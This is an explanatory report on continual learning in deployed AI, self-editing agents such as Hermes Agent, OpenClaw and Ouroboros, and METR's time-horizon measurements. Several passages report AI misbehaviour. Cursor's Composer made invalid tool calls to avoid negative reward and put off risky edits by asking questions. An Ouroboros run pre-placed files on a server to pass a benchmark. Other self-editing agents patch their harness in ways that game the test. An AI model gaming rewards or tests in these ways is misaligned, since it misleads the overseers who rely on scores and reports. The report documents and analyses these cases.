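In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs automated tests to check that the new version is not worse, and releases it. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

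These gains are small and were measured by Cursor, which sells the product, but they come from real programmers at work. The training also produced unwanted behaviour. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward.

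Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain, while a simulated test records a higher score. This helps when users can recognise bad work. But a programmer who keeps a plausible edit with a hidden security flaw would reward the mistake, and the next update would make such edits slightly more likely for everyone.

Frequent updates also make test results go out of date sooner. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote lecture, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model. Cursor can rerun automated tests every five hours, but an outside evaluation that took several weeks would describe a version users no longer had.

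A company's next major release may lose what the previous model learned from live use. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same version of Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2. If Cursor started again from that version, the new model would lack the weight changes Composer 2 had gained from its users, although Cursor could train it on the same records. Other companies can also train models on live use. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* provides open-source software for training a code-completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

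Cursor Tab is a default feature that keeps learning in the strict sense, but it updates one model shared by all its users rather than learning separately how each one works.

### Weights for one customer or one user

Training a separate copy of a large model for every customer would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the cost by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition, called an adapter. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to the whole table as the product of two thin tables, one with 8 columns and the other with 8 rows, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of a short iPhone video.

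Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building commercial AI applications, lets customers tune Gemini models in this way, so weights adapted for one customer are already available as an option. But the customer has to choose examples and start a training job, and the model then stays fixed until the next job. LoRA also works better for small adjustments than for large changes in skill.

Research has made adapters even smaller. Yildirim (2026), in *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training*, keeps a large model fixed and, for each new task, trains a small module placed just before the final classification step. The method matched or beat earlier ones while adding an eighth as many parameters. It was tested on classification tasks, which have a clear set of right answers, unlike most of an assistant's work.

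Engram, a start-up, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders want a model that knows a company as well as an employee of several years does. Cursor said in March 2026 that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Neither plan shows that a deployed model already learns this way.

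The main obstacle to doing this for each user is a lack of data. Updating weights takes many examples, and Tab can learn because its 400 million daily requests all train the model to predict the same thing. A programmer who triggered 4,000 requests in a day would provide one hundred-thousandth of that total. Patel's essay includes no example of a language model that learns different things for different users from live use. Recommender systems, however, have long stored separate weights for each user.

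Letta also raises the problem of whose data to use. If a company trains shared weights on everyone's private conversations, the model may reveal one user's information to another. Separate weights for each user avoid that risk, but the company then has to decide for each user what should count as success, how to weigh recent information against older knowledge, and how to detect forgetting, all without engineers being able to review millions of models individually.

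Asked in January 2026 how models might learn continually, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis called Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature "the first baby steps" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He said personalisation would ideally change the model itself over time, but that this technique "has not been cracked yet". The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic added later in 2026 still work by storing text.

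### Learning kept in text

Deployed agents currently learn from an individual user or team through saved text. According to Letta, memory management, dreaming and learned skills had become central features of Claude Code, OpenClaw and several other agent harnesses by June 2026. Letta sells such technology, so it has an interest in calling it widespread, but Claude Code's memory folder is a clear example.

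When companies replace their models every few months, a customer can carry text notes over to the new model, but weights trained for the old model may be useless in it. Written feedback also carries more information than a reward. A score of −1 shows that a booking went wrong, while a written comment can give the reason, such as a connection that was too short because the flights used different terminals.

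*Panini*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, aims to make better use of such text. Ordinary search systems store documents in pieces, and the model must process the same passages again each time they come up. *Panini* leaves the model unchanged and integrates each new experience into a structured external memory, so some of this processing is done in advance.

Letta nevertheless finds that general-purpose models are poor at writing notes for their own later use. Suppose the travel assistant records that passengers need two hours to change terminals at a certain airport. After several rounds of condensing, the note might say only "allow enough time for connections", which would no longer prevent the mistake. Letta calls this "memory rot". Other notes are too specific to help with new cases, and some have no consistent effect on what the agent does. Letta attributes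 the problem to training that rewards models for completing the current task but not for writing notes that would help with the next one. It proposes separate "memory models", whose reward would depend on how well an agent performs later.

Models can also give a note too much weight. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about apples when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that notes and longer context windows will provide quite useful continual learning during 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough.

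Letta and Patel agree on more than their definitions suggest. Letta expects developers eventually to train some of an agent's notes into its weights, because long contexts are expensive to process. Patel accepts that models learn quickly within a session and wants a way to keep what they learn in the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the same missing connection between what a model reads and what it permanently retains, and argues that recent research may have brought a solution closer than most people assume.

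### Test-time training and self-distillation

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes an input. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The memory network updates its weights when the input differs from what it predicted. If a contract repeated a standard refund clause for 40 pages and then introduced an exception, the exception would cause a larger update than another copy of the standard clause. Test-time training counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the changed weights for later sessions.

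In November 2025, Google followed Titans with Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. The fast layers can take in new information while the slow ones protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard language models on several benchmarks. But the versions Google tested had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, while Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion by outside estimates. The tests measured how well HOPE retained information, not whether it could acquire new skills in real work.

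Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". His criticism applies to most of the field, where people still have to prepare the training data and design rules for which parts of a model to update. An assistant that learned on the job would have to decide for itself which of the day's events were worth learning from.

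On-policy self-distillation addresses part of that problem by using the model as its own teacher. After a long session, the teacher is the model with the whole session in its context window, and the student is the same model without it. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights to bring its prediction at each word closer to the teacher's. In the travel example, if the teacher gave a two-hour connection a 90% probability and the student gave it 30%, training would raise the student's figure.

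The method needs no separate measure of success, and it gives feedback on every word, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for a whole task. But if the student makes an early mistake, it can end up in a situation the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's predictions are of little help. The student also copies whatever the teacher learned from the session, including any wrong conclusions.

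Patel suggests that a model could supplement scarce experience by practising in simulations it builds itself. Patel calls this "dreaming", but unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic features with that name, it would change the model's weights. Patel expects that EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing system, would beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it rehearses dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. But a company's office politics would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

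### What laboratory leaders predicted

Opinions in 2025 differed widely on how hard continual learning would be to solve. Transformer reports that Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in June and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that summer that the problem might be easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

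In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when an AI video editor would be as good as a person who had spent six months learning a client's tastes. Amodei guessed one to three years, with about even odds, and saw a "good chance" that a single model would be able to learn on the job within a year or two. But he doubted that such learning was necessary. He said coding agents were already making Anthropic's engineers more productive, and few users complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at their company.

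Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view, because a model can read the code instead of spending months learning. Both points can be right, since reading works where an organisation has written down what matters, but a video editor's client may never have put their tastes into words. An agent could ask questions and study past edits, as Amodei suggested, but it would have to store what it learned.

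Other researchers still described continual learning as unsolved in 2026. The AI Corner quotes Hassabis as saying that the lack of it was "one of the things holding back agents from doing full tasks". The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* lists continual learning among the biggest unsolved problems in AI, three years after ChatGPT's release. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) asked three researchers what could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that if it did not arrive by then, which he thought unlikely, the most likely explanation would include a failure to solve continual learning.

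In early December 2026, Douglas's forecast had less than a month left, and no leading assistant was known to update its weights from each user's work. The forecast looks more accurate under Letta's definition, since agents now carry more of what they learn from one session to the next, but even Letta considers their notes too unreliable for long-term improvement. Amodei's forecast of a year or two runs until February 2028.

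## Which deployed agents rewrite their own instructions or code?

Two open-source agents, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, write and revise their own skill files by default, without asking the user first. At Warp, which makes a terminal and coding environment, agents propose such edits and a person approves them. Few deployed agents also rewrite the program that runs them. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has done so in public since February 2026.

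### Four things an agent can change

A skill file affects only the tasks that use it, while the standing prompt affects everything the agent does because the harness loads it into context every session. The harness code sets which tools the model has and when a run ends, so a change there takes effect even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. The improvement procedure reviews past work and chooses the next edit, so changing it influences every later edit.

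| What changes | Example in the travel assistant | Where it exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill file | Allow two hours for connections that change terminal | Default in Hermes Agent and OpenClaw; with human approval at Warp |
| Standing prompt | Confirm the dates before every search | Possible in Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and some coding agents |
| Harness code | Block payment until a program has checked the passport date | Ouroboros; otherwise mostly research |
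| Improvement procedure | Study successful bookings as well as failed ones | Mostly research |

According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw can alter their prompts, skills and workflows but not their core code. Commercial coding agents can also edit their standing prompts. For example, any agent with permission to edit files can change Claude Code's CLAUDE.md files.

### Warp's loop

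Warp's engineers complained that their code review agent made unhelpful comments. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that the team first rewrote the prompt by hand after failures, which helped but took too much work to keep up. The underlying problem was that an engineer's feedback disappeared when the session ended.

Warp now gives each agent a base skill, which contains the instructions for the task, and an improver skill. The improver skill runs on a schedule, compares the agent's suggestions with people's responses, and proposes a small edit to the base skill.

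Segner describes one such edit. A triage agent labels bug reports and feature requests in Warp's public code repository. On one request, it left off the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing a specification. A maintainer commented that the label was missing and explained why it belonged there. Later, the scheduled agent ran a script that collected recent requests with comments like this one. It then opened a pull request to change the triage agent's instructions so that it would apply the label whenever a request describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided what the interface should look like. A person approved the change, and the triage agent used it on its next run.

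The edit depended on the maintainer's written explanation, because a thumbs-down would not have identified the missing label. Warp assumes some feedback will be wrong and advises other developers to limit whose comments count and to have a person check either the feedback or the finished edit.

Warp runs separate loops for writing specifications, reviewing code and sorting requests, in a project with hundreds of contributors and thousands of code reviews. Segner doesn't report how much the reviews improved. About 800,000 developers use Warp each month, but that figure doesn't show how many people use a self-editing agent, because the loops Segner describes maintain Warp's own code.

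### Skills saved without approval

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, can make the same kind of edit without a maintainer. It is instructed to save a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, found a way past an error or received a correction from the user. About every ten turns, a background review looks for further lessons. Users can require approval for every edit, but this setting is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*.

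The background review can also rewrite skills that the user wrote by hand or installed from elsewhere, according to Nous Research's *Curator*. "Pinning" a skill prevents the agent from deleting it but not from changing its text. Hermes Agent records each edit in a ledger, and the user can reverse individual edits from there. It also archives its own skills when they go unused, by default after 30 days.

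OpenClaw was more cautious at first. An early reference page, *Skill workshop plugin*, described its self-written skills as experimental and off by default, and recommended that users approve each proposal. The summary that came with release 2026.5.7, *Skill Workshop plugin*, still listed "pending review" as part of the feature. In an undated blog post, *Skill Workshop*, OpenClaw justified the review by pointing out that a mistake in a skill carries over into later work.

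By release 2026.10.4, OpenClaw had changed the default so that the agent edited its skills without asking, and it kept no copy of the old version, according to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide. A test release on 15 October removed the approval option and added saved versions with an undo command. OpenClaw's current reference page, also titled *Skill Workshop*, lists approval as an option again, but automatic editing is still the default.

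| | Warp's loop | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts an edit | A scheduled review of people's feedback | The task itself, or a background review | The task itself, or a background review |
| Approval beforehand | Yes | Optional, off by default | Optional, off by default |
| Skills it can change | The base skill of each agent | Any skill, including the user's own | Only skills the agent has saved for itself |
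| How to reverse an edit | Another change to the repository | Ledger of edits | Saved versions and an undo command |

Users can undo a change only if they know about it. OpenClaw shows a notice in its control panel, but it posts one in messaging apps only if the user turns that on. Someone who talks to the agent only through a messaging app might never learn that it had rewritten a procedure.

Both agents check the text of an edit. OpenClaw rejects skills that contain passwords or other secrets, and Hermes Agent warns about skills that are too long or read like a log of one incident. These checks don't repeat the task to see whether the new procedure works better than the old one. The documentation also doesn't show how many users keep automatic editing switched on.

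### Agents that rewrite their harness

Research on agents that edit their own code usually includes a test of whether the edits improve performance, which these products lack. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison gave an agent basic coding tools and let it edit its own program. Its success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub.

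The agent studied the results of its earlier versions, identified what had gone wrong and changed its code to fix it. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes two of the changes. The agent originally had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, so it built an editor that changed only the necessary lines. By the ninth round, it had added a tool for finding functions and variables in large programs. A human engineer would probably have made the same improvements.

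The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI introduced in 2025, searches more broadly by keeping an archive of agent versions. It picks one, has a language model propose a change to its code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Successful variants join the archive, so the search can return to an older version if a newer line of changes stops improving. AlphaSignal's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves* reports that the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, and on Polyglot, another programming test, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would change its code only after proving the change beneficial. A language model agent can't produce such proofs, so the newer system relies on test scores.

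Programming suits this method because an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code should also get better at fixing its own. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related assumption in these systems, that the highest-scoring versions are the most promising to modify further. This may not hold, because a version might score well through a shortcut that makes its code harder to extend.

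Later work removed the need for a fixed improvement procedure. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes "hyperagents", which combine the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits in one program, so the editing part can rewrite itself. According to AlphaSignal, a hyperagent that designed a reward for training a four-legged robot raised its score from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a human-designed reward. On a paper-judging task, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.710, but much of that gain came from having any method at all, since the agent began with none.

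An agent that edits its own harness can make a mistake that stops the editing process. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each editing session runs on the harness that the previous session produced. In one session, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrote a test script that never finished, and the session ran out of time. After such a failure, the system starts a repair session, in which the agent receives the record of the failure and changes only what is needed to prevent another one.

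Much of the research in 2026 kept the model fixed and improved harnesses that already worked fairly well. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* reports one method that raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds. Another method raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, from 59% to 78%.

Many of the edits behind such gains are simple. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that agents often fail by stopping too early. Self-improving harnesses therefore tend to add a required check before a run can end, such as confirming that the output file exists or running the program's tests. Adding this check consistently produces one of the largest gains on coding and terminal benchmarks.

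Ouroboros lets an agent in daily use edit itself. Its longest-running public copy, called Hope, talks with people by voice, email, Discord and four other channels. Users can suggest changes, but Hope decides which ones to make. For example, after people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added code to block exact duplicates. Before a change takes effect, the system runs automatic checks and has other models review it. Hope can't raise its own spending limit, and the operator's stop command works without going through the agent. By 6 August 2026, after 161 days, the experiment had spent about $110,600 on models.

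Razzhigaev and colleagues also compared frozen versions of the harness with human-built ones. After an audit, Ouroboros scored 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Code scored 83.8%, but the two systems used different models. With the same model, Ouroboros solved 58.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's Codex solved 59.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On GAIA, a test of research with tools, Ouroboros scored 78.2% and Claude Code scored 78.8%. Ouroboros did better on CL-Bench, which measures learning across a series of tasks, scoring 0.230 against Claude Code's 0.186 with the same model. The researchers had switched off changes to the core code for that test, so the result is better evidence for Ouroboros's memory than for its self-editing.

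Developers can also install an open-source coding harness that the company Prime Intellect launched in August 2026. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas criticise harnesses whose prompts, skills and memory never adapt to what the agent learns during a run. With Claude Opus 5, their harness scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, above the reported result for human experts.

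### Edits that only help on the test

An agent can raise its score with an edit that doesn't help with other tasks. Suppose the travel assistant fails one of 20 practice bookings because a connection in Frankfurt is too short. It could add the rule "always take the later flight from Frankfurt" or the rule about changing terminals. Either would fix the booking and raise the score equally, but only the second would help a traveller in Madrid. Detecting this problem, called overfitting, requires testing the assistant on bookings it did not see when it wrote the rule.

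In *RRSI*, Lee (2026) tested self-editing agents on coding, office work and engineering design. Self-editing raised scores by up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to develop the edits, and by up to 4.7 points on five unfamiliar benchmarks. These are the largest gains in each group, so they can't be used to calculate how much of a typical improvement carries over. Lee had already tried to limit overfitting by capping how many edits the agent could combine, screening out edits that seemed specific to a benchmark, and removing changes that were too small or too expensive to be worth keeping.

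*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tested each model on tasks that it had already failed three times in a row, and let it learn only from failed attempts. It tested three methods, which changed the agent's memory, skills or harness. The agents learned to repair the failures they had studied, but this did not generalise to new tasks. An agent in ordinary use would also have successes to learn from, so it might do better.

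*Reglos* (Liu, 2026) describes a personal memory agent with a built-in test for generalisation. A coding agent studies failures and proposes patches to the harness, which selects what the model sees from the user's records. A critic model from a different family then looks for patches that game the benchmark. After Liu freezes the harness, a fixed evaluator decides whether to accept further patches. The aim is to keep only patches that help beyond the failures they were written to fix.

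With Qwen3.8-27B, Reglos scored 84.0% on the standard version of LongMemEval and 61.3% on PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 87.2% and 57.5%. It beat Mem0 and other memory systems that used the same models. These comparisons show that Reglos works well as a whole, but not how much its checks on patches contributed.

The edits that *Self-Harness* (2026) kept were specific to each model and type of task, so an edit that helps one model may not help another. For example, one edit limited the number of tool messages so that the agent would stop exploring and start writing code. This limit would only hinder a model that doesn't explore for too long.

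With a fixed test, an agent also stops improving once it has learned everything the test can measure. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that the test defines progress as well as measuring it. Iacob's team makes the test harder as the agent improves, but this makes it more difficult to compare this month's version of the agent with last month's.

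Agents can also pass a test without doing the task it is meant to check. Razzhigaev and colleagues audited Ouroboros's successful runs on Terminal-Bench and found one in which the agent had placed files on a web server in advance instead of building the system meant to deliver them. They asked the benchmark's maintainers to count that run as a failure. An undetected shortcut like this could become a permanent part of an agent that edits itself.

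### How bad edits accumulate

Even a capable model often makes its harness worse. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3.5 Flash received full records of an agent's failures on simulated household tasks and could change how the harness handled them. Of its 39 valid patches, 21 lowered the success rate, 12 raised it and 6 had no effect. Overall success fell from 41.6% to 35.4%. On tasks that required collecting two objects, the worst patch forced the agent to put the first one down too early, and success in that batch fell from seven out of ten to zero.

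*AutoSaddler* (2026) found that patches fixed 57–59% of the failures they targeted, depending on which part of the harness they changed, but that 14–19% caused regressions, breaking something that had worked. If each patch independently had a 14% chance of causing a regression, ten patches would have about a 22% chance of causing none (0.86¹⁰). Edits to written instructions caused regressions 17% of the time, compared with 8% for edits to executable code. The skills that Hermes Agent and OpenClaw save are mostly written instructions, the riskier kind, but a bad skill harms only the tasks that use it.

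Written lessons can also conflict. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, warn that if an agent only adds to its store, the store will fill with duplicates, outdated advice and rules that apply too widely. If the travel assistant has one note to prefer direct flights and another to take the cheapest fare, its behaviour may depend on which note it retrieves. They recommend comparing each new lesson with the existing ones, then merging, replacing or rejecting it.

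One remedy is to wait for more evidence before making an edit. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data. The system collects possible repairs across several events and proposes an edit only when enough of them point to the same cause. This avoids rewriting a procedure because of one faulty data feed, but it delays fixes to real problems.

Another way to catch harmful edits is to retest old tasks after every edit. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) turns an agent's past successes into tests of what a skill should achieve. On hidden tests, which included reworded versions of old requests, the skills passed 90.3% of the time, compared with 71.0% with a simpler method that checked outputs against exact saved copies. In a separate trial with 600 edits, half of them harmful, the system missed 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly reversed 8% of the others.

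Agents are worse at anticipating failures they haven't seen. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write and improve programs that could do a task without calling a model at every step. The agents also wrote checks meant to call them back if something went wrong. When the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five areas. The failures were detectable, since a monitor built from records of normal runs caught most of them in three areas. The strongest agent wrote much better checks once the researchers told it that nothing else would call it back.

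Some problems require information missing from an agent's own experience. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a skill built from facts in the agent's training examples raised accuracy on short factual questions only from 5.0% to 6.3%. A brief human-written skill that told the model to ask for facts it couldn't recall removed most of its wrong guesses. Warp's maintainers supply outside information when they explain why a label was missing.

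### When staff use AI to write the next version

Companies also use AI to develop AI products, which is different from an agent changing itself while in use. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer behind Claude Code, stopped writing code by hand in November 2025, according to Adaline's *The Self-Improving Agent Is A Production Pattern Now*. His case doesn't establish what share of Anthropic's code is written by AI. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was "instrumental in creating itself". The same essay reports that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, to automate AI research.

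In these cases people decide what to build and when to release it. Cherny used AI to write the next release of Claude Code, but a copy on a customer's computer doesn't rewrite its own program. It gets the new code through an update, like any other software.

Warp uses agents to develop its product by helping to write or review new features of its terminal. In the same repository, the triage agent's improver changes the rule for "ready to spec". A count of AI-written code could include both, but only the rule change is evidence of self-editing, because it edits the system's own instructions.

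## How long do agents work on one task without a person?

Most uninterrupted runs are short. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. That week is the time a person would have needed, whereas the Claude Code figures measure how long the agent ran.

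### Three kinds of duration

Suppose the travel assistant arranges flights for a conference of 200 people. The job would take a human travel agent 40 hours of working time. The assistant finishes in six hours of clock time, but it stops after two hours to ask whether the budget covers business class, so its longest stretch without a person is four hours. A faster model would shorten the six hours but not change the 40. If the user answered the budget question in advance, the same model could work the full six hours without a person.

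News reports sometimes confuse how long an agent runs with how long a person would take to do the same task. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that over half of the successful "4-8 hour tasks" its researchers gave to agents involved at least one human intervention. The hours were an estimate of how long a person would take, but Fortune (2026) wrote that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours". The agents probably ran for much less time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

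### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure based on human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if the successful attempts took two hours and eight hours, it is a four-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4). An agent built on the model being tested then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

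METR next fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. Using the logarithm means that going from five minutes to ten counts as the same step as going from five hours to ten. If H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and k is the slope of the curve, the chance of success is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · log₂(H/t)))

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and its log-odds of success fall by an illustrative 0.7 with each doubling of task length, its 80% horizon is about three hours. An 80% chance of success requires k · log₂(H/t) to equal ln 4, or about 1.39, where k is the slope of 0.7, H is the 50% horizon and t is the task length. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives 1.98, so 12 hours must be halved almost twice.

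| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 20% |
| 24 hours | 33% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 67% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 39 minutes | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 99% |

The last two rows matter most to someone considering letting an agent handle a company's payments unsupervised. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and broken tasks would affect the result more.

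An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time, on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kinds of task an agent handles well can therefore do much better than the average.

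METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR also times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

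### Growth since 2023

METR's original data showed the longest time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. That is about sevenfold growth per year instead of less than fivefold. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepens the trend.

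| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

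METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The mistake was in regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The estimate of about 12 hours comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after the correction. The table's first four rows date from January, before METR found the mistake, so small differences between models mean little.

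Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks of about that length and longer. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. With so few long tasks, success or failure on two or three of them can move the result by many hours.

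When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours would both pass nearly all of those tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released on 20 November 2026, uses much longer tasks. Faisal cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length, or horizon, doubles about every 110 days. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, the length of a typical work week.

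The update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Training may be part of the reason, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and a program can't easily check whether a test is well designed.

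Two outside analyses support the upward trend but not the exact hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting the attempts at which people failed would raise horizons by 28–47%, because METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

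Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes a person doubles. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. A model could therefore progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks far more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in earlier time horizons. It can't explain the growth from one hour to 12, because difficulty in that range rises roughly as METR assumes.

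### Results on real work

Agents do less well on tasks that AI companies' own staff give them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

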